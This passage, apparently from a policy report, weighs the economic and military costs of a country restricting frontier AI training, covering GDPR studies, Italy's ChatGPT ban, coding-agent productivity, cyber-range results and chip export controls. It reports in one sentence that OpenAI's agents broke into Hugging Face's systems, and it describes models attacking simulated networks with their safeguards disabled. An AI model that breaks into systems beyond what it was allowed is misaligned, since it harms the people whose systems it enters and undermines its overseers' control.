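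American controls on encryption had a longer-lasting effect on foreign competition. In the 1990s Americans could write and use strong encryption at home, but for much of the decade they could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which a determined attacker could break. This gave foreign companies a good reason to sell the stronger products that American companies generally could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. RSA, a leading American encryption company, set up a subsidiary in Australia to sell strong encryption from there.

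The government relaxed the controls in January 2000. Sixteen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar's *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* found that 546 of 865 products, or 63%, came from outside the United States. How much the controls contributed to this is unclear, since foreign programmers would have written some encryption software anyway. American companies still came to dominate browsers, phones and cloud services, so the controls evidently didn't destroy the country's software industry.

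A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer. If frontier AI needs thousands of scarce chips, foreign developers would take longer to replace a country's lost output than they would with encryption, unless that country's companies moved their staff and chips abroad.

Relocation also reduces the benefit of a restriction. Climate economists call this *leakage*, as when a factory closes under a carbon tax and its production moves to a country without one. If a country stops 100 units of risky AI work and 60 reappear abroad, it bears the economic cost of stopping all 100, but the worldwide total falls by only 40. How much one country can reduce the danger by stopping therefore depends heavily on leakage, which nobody has measured well for AI.

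### Products that foreign companies withhold

Companies sometimes threaten to leave a market whose rules they dislike. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if its planned AI rules proved too hard to follow. Within days, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Companies have delayed launches more often than they have left a market. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until that July, after Irish regulators had raised questions about privacy. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, and blamed an EU competition law for the delay. Meta went further in 2024 by excluding EU residents and companies from the licence for its open-weight models that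 can process images, though Europeans could still use products others had built with them.

These companies wanted to influence regulators, so their explanations deserve some caution. A company may also launch late because it hasn't finished translating or testing a product. A wait of four or five months is a modest loss for most users, but it matters more to a software firm whose American competitors can build on the new model straight away.

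These delays came from rules about personal data, competition and the sale of products, not from rules against development. A country that only forbids training on its own soil gives foreign companies no reason to stay away. But if it thinks a kind of model is too dangerous to build, it will find it awkward to let its citizens rent one from abroad. If it bars foreign models of that kind, it also bears the economic costs of restricting use.

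The EU's AI Act provides limited evidence about the economic effects of restricting AI development, because it mainly governs AI that companies put on the European market and exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The EU has also postponed the duties on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so economists can't yet measure how those duties affect investment or where firms locate. Once they have data, they will have to separate these effects from an investment boom and from the effects of privacy and competition law.

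### Compliance costs and small firms

Compliance hurts small firms because much of its cost is fixed. A lawyer who writes a privacy policy charges about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a million.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model of phone apps in which a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of developing it. The GDPR raises that cost. It also lowers revenue, because most apps earn money from advertising that uses personal data. Suppose a developer expects an app to earn €12,000 and cost €10,000 to develop. If compliance adds €1,500 to the cost and takes €1,000 off the revenue, the developer would spend €11,500 to earn €11,000, and so doesn't launch the app. The developer would still launch an app expected to earn €1 million.

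Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and some that look marginal would have become hits. A rule that discourages marginal projects therefore also removes some very good ones.

Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which fits the idea that the law discouraged apps that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed. They estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps and total usage would fall by 30.6%.

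These numbers may be wrong, because Google was clearing out its store at the same time, as researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it had never before removed outdated apps on such a scale. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, similar to the share it had lost before. Downloads from the app stores grew by about 16% over the year.

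The Oxford researchers thought Google's purge explained most of the disappearances, and that its stricter reviews and new search methods might explain much of the fall in new apps. Their case against the "one-third" figure is strong, because if the law had driven out a third of all apps, the effect should have shown up at Apple too. They claimed only that Janßen and colleagues couldn't separate the GDPR's effect from that of Google's actions, not that the GDPR had no effect.

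A survey in the same paper avoids that problem. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues asked 650 German app developers about the law. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of it, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. 85% listed administrative burdens as a challenge, and 48% listed additional costs. The survey may understate the law's effect because it missed developers who had already left the business. It may also overstate the effect, since developers may blame a regulation for a product that was failing anyway. Even so, one in eleven developers holding back a finished app is a real loss, though much smaller than a halving of new apps.

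A development restriction with a high compute threshold should spare most small firms. A company that can afford a thousand H100 chips for several months can also afford legal help. The burden grows if officials need every owner of a few dozen chips to register, or if a government lowers the threshold as methods improve, because small firms would then have to pay to prove that they aren't doing restricted development.

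### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block restricted only the use of AI, since OpenAI builds its models elsewhere. Because it was sudden, economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries before and after.

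*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italy's ban on ChatGPT cut the output of Italian programmers by about 50% for two business days. It used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Output soon recovered, apparently because people got round the block. Google's index of Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on its 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. Use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%.

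The 50% figure is the drop in the chance that a programmer published a *release*, a finished version of a program that others can download. About 2.4% of these programmers did so on a normal day, so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

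Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. The new paper covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the code people produced. The one exception was that the chance of a user closing an issue (resolving a reported bug or task) on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

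Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been wasting time on answers they couldn't recognise as wrong, though they concede that ChatGPT might instead have distracted people.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. It found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and changes submitted for review. It also reduced the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%.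 The productivity loss was largest for less experienced programmers, the group that Kreitmeir and Raschky thought had benefited.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to give their estimate more weight when judging the effects of a lasting restriction. But a longer window also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results, and the two teams used different measures and comparison countries. It is reasonable to conclude that the ban reduced programmers' output by between zero and several percent, and that nobody knows whether novices gained or lost.

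Investors apparently expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. A slightly later draft by Bertomeu and colleagues found a larger effect on smaller companies. A 9% gap is hard to explain by one month without a chatbot that was then five months old. Investors may have feared a longer ban or more regulation, or other news may have hit the same companies.

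The effect on financial analysts is easier to interpret. In the peer-reviewed article *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian analysts with foreign ones who covered the same companies. The Italians used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts.

The Italian figures probably underestimate the losses from a tougher rule. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type, and anyone with a VPN could reach ChatGPT. AI tools were also far weaker in 2023 than in 2026. But a country that restricted only AI development would leave its programmers with all these tools, so Italy's experience would hardly apply to it.

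### How much finished software the best tools add

By 2026 programmers were using AI much more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public changes on GitHub credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. A country that lost access to such tools would lose the useful software they add, but the paper cautions that rising activity doesn't establish how much that is.

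Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, provide the best evidence so far. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, using Microsoft's internal records to see when each one took up an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by then so many people used AI privately that current non-users made a poor comparison. They then tracked *commits*, which are saved bundles of changes to code, and later stages of the work. Each row of the table includes the tools in the rows above it:

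| Tools adopted | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% | 10% |
| Agents that write code alongside the developer | 140% | 30% |
| Agents that work on a task alone | 180% | no separate estimate |

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the last cell has no figure because agents that work alone can't release software directly. Developers using all the tools together worked on about 50% more projects.

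Reversing these gains gives an estimate of the loss. If developers in one country had all the tools and those in another had none, the second group would make 64% fewer commits (1/2.8 of the first group's total) but only 23% fewer releases (1/1.3). With autocomplete alone, the second group would make half as many commits and about 15% fewer releases. A politician who measured the damage by commits instead of releases would exaggerate it roughly threefold.

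Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a *weak-link* model. Someone has to review, test and publish code after a machine has written it, and extra code can't make up for a missing reviewer. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. If code X and human effort H matter equally, a single stage of production at that elasticity looks like this:

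output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H both equal 1, output is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and people work no harder, output rises to 1.24. Even if AI supplied unlimited free code, output would reach only 1.26. The equal weights are a simplification and the full model has several stages, but the example shows why adding more and more code raises output so little.

The gap is wider still when it comes to people using the software. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and the software site SourceForge. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, particularly on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. More of them failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the apps are bad or users need more time to discover them.

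Other measures of software output also show little change. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that the typical package among the 1,500 most downloaded for the programming language Python had five or six releases in 2025, about the same as in 2018. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds that activity in open-source projects that adopted AI was already growing before adoption and showed no reliable jump afterward.

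A country that gave up the best tools could still face a real economic loss. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit may be, and they had only indirect evidence about quality. A 30% rise in releases is also large by the standards of most technologies, and losing it every year would be noticeable. The human bottlenecks may also ease. Demirer told Eastwood that firms could use smaller teams and move people to the later stages of development, and AI could take over more of the reviewing. A country's loss from doing without the tools would then rise, possibly quickly.

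The loss would also vary by country. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses a classifier to detect AI-written code in over 30 million contributions to Python projects. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI was helping to write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used it most, but only experienced ones became more productive. A country with many experienced programmers would therefore lose more by restricting AI, if that pattern still holds for newer tools.

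### Bradford's argument and the power of a large market

Some scholars think regulation doesn't have to cost much. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that strict digital rules don't explain why Europe has produced fewer large technology companies than the United States. She blames a fragmented internal market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a weaker ability to attract foreign talent.

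Abiri disputes the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment often flows toward regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review of research on environmental regulation, which found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness.

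The GDPR studies suggest that the claim about investment is too optimistic, at least in the short run. They are more consistent with Bradford's point, since a rule can reduce investment somewhat without being the main reason a region lags. The gap between European and American technology companies opened long before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

Neither argument transfers easily to a ban on development. Emission standards could help Tesla because they left carmakers free to build a cleaner car. A company barred from training a frontier model has no compliant version of that product to sell, though it might do well with smaller or more specialised systems. Abiri's examples of rules are licensing, safety testing and disclosure, which allow development to continue.

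A large market's rules can also spread beyond its borders. Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", because global companies often apply EU standards everywhere when running two versions of a product is expensive. She argued that the effect is strongest when a regulator governs something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules.

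A country that restricts only the development of AI will find it hard to make the restriction work beyond its borders. Researchers, chips and money can all move, and a developer that leaves can keep selling to its customers in the country. The country can change that by also restricting what is sold there, as the EU did when it banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, wherever the testing took place. It could bar from its market any AI model whose developer had broken its limits on training.

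Whether developers would obey a country's restrictions depends on how much they earn there. The Oxford researchers report that Europe produced less than 18% of Google Play's revenue in 2018. If an AI developer earned 18% of its revenue in the restricting market, it would comply only if compliance cost it less than 18% of its worldwide revenue. Extra safety tests would probably cost less than that. Giving up frontier models might cost more, particularly if a rival that stayed out of the market could then take the developer's customers everywhere else. In that case, developers would withhold products from the country, as described above.

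Most countries would do better to import AI. They already use AI that they don't build, and they benefit when a foreign model helps a local hospital or factory. Competition has made this cheap. Abiri reports that the price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. A country that stopped building frontier AI but kept importing it would lose the developers' profits, wages and taxes, and the skills that spread from developers to other firms, but it would keep most of the productivity gains that Demirer and colleagues measured.

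A country that restricts AI alone would also depend on suppliers it doesn't control. *The Customer Is the Builder* attributes 87% of the AI-credited changes it counted to a single tool, Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic. A foreign government or company could cut off such a tool or raise its price, and a country without its own AI developers would struggle to replace it. Open-weight models that its users have already downloaded would offer some protection.

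Importing AI has another drawback if a country restricts development for fear of disaster, because its AI customers help pay for the next frontier model abroad. The more completely imports replace what the country used to build, the less it loses economically and the less it slows AI development elsewhere.

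## Military advantage and why the burden falls on leading countries

A country that stops building frontier AI can still import it for its banks and hospitals, but its armed forces and intelligence agencies can't rely on imports in the same way. A rival won't sell its best tools for espionage or sabotage, and even a friendly supplier may hold them back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would initially get the most advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its forthcoming model. The military objection to a unilateral restriction is therefore harder to answer than the economic one, at least if frontier AI makes a country stronger in war.

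### How AI could make a country stronger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most ambitious case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military research, so a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm everyone else. In their view, it could subdue its enemies while leaving their nuclear weapons intact, using new drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's infrastructure. It could even escape nuclear deterrence altogether, with sensors that reveal every submarine and mobile missile launcher or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

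Nobody has built any of this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that a first strike would be reliable, for practical reasons. The attacker would have to disable almost every warhead at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

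His argument is strong for the United States and China, but most countries have no nuclear weapons to fall back on. Nuclear deterrence also hasn't stopped rivals from spying on each other or breaking into each other's networks.

There is some evidence for more ordinary military uses of AI, though it is uneven:

| Use | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Tests on simulated networks and real software | Success against alert defenders, and value in a war |
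| Intelligence and targeting | Military exercises | A lasting edge over a rival with similar tools |
| Autonomous weapons | Reports from Ukraine | How much frontier models would improve them |
| Weapons research | Tests of how far AI helps novices in biology | New weapons from expert military laboratories |

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University described how an American army corps used intelligence software called the Maven Smart System to find and choose targets. In exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting operation that had needed roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, so the saving in combat may be less than a hundredfold, but even a much smaller saving would be large.

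In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar (2025) found that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 10% to 20% of the time under manual control and around 70% to 80% of the time when software guided the final approach. These figures come from field reports rather than controlled trials. The software is small enough to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, so a development restriction with a high compute threshold would not cover it. A country could therefore give up frontier training and still build better drones.

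The ambitious case most needs evidence about weapons research, but the best measurements are of non-experts, and military laboratories already employ experts. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The result therefore supports Fearon's other worry, that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, more than it supports the idea that AI will give a great power new ones.

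### Cyber operations, where the evidence is best

An intruder attacking a computer network has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get in, and move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. A spy also has to stay hidden, sometimes for years. Researchers can test most of these steps separately, without attacking anyone.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measured progress by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

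The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also capped how much text each model could process, because without the cap the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a length.

The institute also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

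AISI responded with a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a special workstation for administrators. A model starts with a connection but no login details, and must obtain the scrambled form of the research network's administrator password. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI planted no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, and that AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026.

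On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved the range in every completed run. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
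|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was only a few months older than the models that never failed. If two countries' models differed by as much, the country a few months ahead could briefly be the only one of the two able to break into a well-secured network without human help. The attacks were also cheap. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000.

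The test was easier than a real attack, though. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and nobody was watching for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

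AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. This is a serious limitation when estimating what criminals can do with a public chatbot, but it matters much less when comparing countries, because a government with its own frontier developers could have them remove the safeguards.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, on 1 September 2026. Under the company's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

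OpenAI based the rating partly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the company suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test. This one used 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, all disclosed between June and August. On the new test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

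OpenAI judged its own model to be Critical, but an outside test had less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two accounts may differ because the targets were different or because OpenAI's experts gave the model more help.

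The outside test by Irregular also points to a weakness that matters for espionage. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, barely above the 51% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol.

Governments are already dealing with attackers who use AI. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though we can't tell from the label "AI-assisted" how much AI contributed. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of what they do.

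Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems and fix them before anyone attacks. Whoever has the best model first gets a head start on both attack and defense. A country that restricts AI development therefore risks losing some of its ability to do either, unless an ally shares its models.

### Why the cost is uneven

If New Zealand banned the training of frontier models, the ban would have almost no effect on the country or on AI progress elsewhere. No frontier developer would have to close, New Zealand's armed forces would keep using whatever their allies supply, and AI would advance at the same speed in the rest of the world.

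If the United States did the same, it would close most of the world's leading developers. It would give up early access to new cyber capabilities, which the British tests suggest is valuable, and its rivals would eventually gain that access instead. But the most capable AI would also stop improving until another country caught up. Restraint would therefore do the most good in the countries that would lose the most from it, and their governments can reasonably complain that other countries lose very little by urging restraint.

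If China, which is in second place, stopped frontier training while the United States carried on, it would fall further behind militarily, but the frontier would advance almost as fast. China's decision would affect the global pace mainly through American politics, if Congress and the White House felt less need to hurry.

A leading country might try to escape the burden by banning commercial frontier training but exempting its military laboratories. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this is awkward because the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and the systems are often functionally identical. A military laboratory that trains a general-purpose frontier model would recreate much of the danger the ban was meant to prevent. Rivals would also notice the exemption, and would probably treat the ban as a cover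 for a weapons programme.

### How long a lead would last

How much a leading country loses by restricting AI research depends on how soon its rivals catch up. A simple calculation can illustrate the possibilities, but it is not a forecast.

Let the lead be m months. Suppose the leader now moves at a fraction f of full speed and the follower at a fraction g. After t months the leader has gained ft months of progress and the follower gt, so the remaining lead is m + ft − gt. That reaches zero when:

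t = m/(g − f)

If the follower is no faster than the leader, the lead never disappears. Otherwise:

| Leader's speed (f) | Follower's speed (g) | A 4-month lead is gone after | A 7-month lead is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stopped) | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0 (stopped) | 0.5 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 months | 28 months |

If the leader stops, the follower might slow down too, because it has less to copy. Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*, and they learn from what leading companies publish and sell. If nobody is ahead of them, they have to find the next improvement themselves.

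The same reasoning shows how much time the world gains if the leader stops for good. If the leader would have reached a capability in T months, a follower m months behind, working at a fraction g of full speed, reaches it in (m + T)/g months. With a 4-month lead and a capability 12 months away, a follower at full speed needs 16 months, so the world gains 4. A follower that manages only half speed without anyone to copy needs 32 months, so the world gains 20. Whether followers depend on the leader is therefore worth more study than the exact length of the lead.

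After its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Even a complete national stop of two weeks would use up only about an eighth of a 4-month lead. But at that rate, a full stop meant to last for years would use up the whole lead within months.

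### How large the lead is

Some researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. People often quote the two gaps as though they were the same. The results overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, but a Chinese company can keep its best model private, and an American company can publish one.

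In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber capabilities alone, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model in AISI's test was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It did about as well on individual tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it had few networks to test on.

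Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the average covers three years, the current gap may be different.

A model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated it jointly and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it still beat GLM-5.2, and suggests that distillation may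 explain the shortfall. If so, copying leading models this way has helped Chinese developers less with the hardest cyber work than with other skills, and they might fall further behind if the leaders stopped providing models to copy.

A lead of a few months is also worth more when AI improves quickly, which makes leading countries more reluctant to give it up. If the length of cyber task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a country four months behind has models that can handle tasks only about 55% as long as the leader's can. If it doubles every eight months, the figure is about 71%.

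Release dates are an imperfect measure of the lead. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, which would make the true lead longer. AISI's tests may also understate what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027, according to Diario TI. That would be between about four and 15 months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so even a well-informed official isn't sure whether the lead is short or fairly comfortable.

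### What the leading countries control

Leading countries bear most of the burden of restraint, but they and their allies control most of what a follower needs to catch up. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, because whoever controls the supply can influence who gets the technology.

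A leading country that slows down can use this control to slow its followers too. In the table above, a leader at half speed loses a four-month lead in eight months against a follower at full speed. If a chip shortage holds the follower to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 16 months.

The United States has tried to create such a shortage since October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands followed with limits on equipment. The Dutch government had already been preventing ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China since 2019.

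The chip controls began with a large gap. Nvidia quickly designed chips for China that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them just inside the limits, and the United States didn't block them until a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on 2,048 of these chips. DeepSeek bought them while they were legal, which weakens critics' claim that the company is proof the controls failed. So does a 2024 statement by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

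Controls on equipment seem to have been more effective. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its worldwide sample was in the United States and 15% was in China. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose what they have. The split also reflects much higher American investment, so the controls don't account for all of it.

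Smugglers have made up some of the shortage. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese buyers obtained restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $1 billion in three months of 2025. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export chips worth $160 million.

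The middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is 68 times the number in DeepSeek's cluster, so smuggling can certainly supply a serious developer. But it is only 1.4 times the 100,000 H100 chips that the American company xAI put in a single data centre in 2024, and the smuggled chips would be spread among many buyers who can't easily get repairs or technical support. Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls considerably, but they still have some effect. The range of estimates is too wide to support a much firmer conclusion, since its upper end would fill several frontier clusters.

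Chinese companies can also get around the shortage legally by renting chips in data centres abroad, which the export rules have mostly not prevented. The American government has loosened the rules as well. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A country that worries that restricting AI development would shrink its lead could lose some of that lead through its trade policy anyway.

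AISI's figures suggest that chip controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from keeping up. The gap it measured on cyber tasks narrowed while the controls were in force, and Chinese open-weight models narrowed it. The gap might have closed entirely without the controls, or the controls might matter less for building one good model than for running thousands of copies at once, which a large cyber campaign would require. Nobody has found a convincing way to tell these possibilities apart.

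No leading country has this power to itself, either. The United States needs Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese cooperation to keep chips scarce, and companies in all four places lose sales as a result. Countries with no frontier developer can therefore matter a lot. The Netherlands could change the pace of AI for years through a decision about ASML's exports, even though a Dutch ban on frontier training would barely affect it. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, much as American limits on encryption exports encouraged foreign programmers to write their own encryption software. Lithography machines are far harder to replace than encryption software, but the longer a restriction has to last, the less its supporters can count on China still needing foreign machines.

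## How competitive pressure has changed AI laws

No government has banned frontier training, so the economic and military losses from such a ban are still forecasts. But fear of those losses may already have weakened milder rules. If it has, we should find officials citing a rival's progress, then delaying requirements, narrowing them or making them voluntary, and other governments loosening their own rules in response.

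A government can weaken a rule for reasons other than competitive pressure, such as lobbying, unfinished technical standards or an election. The order of events and the duties the government chose to weaken help identify the reason.

### Europe's postponed rules

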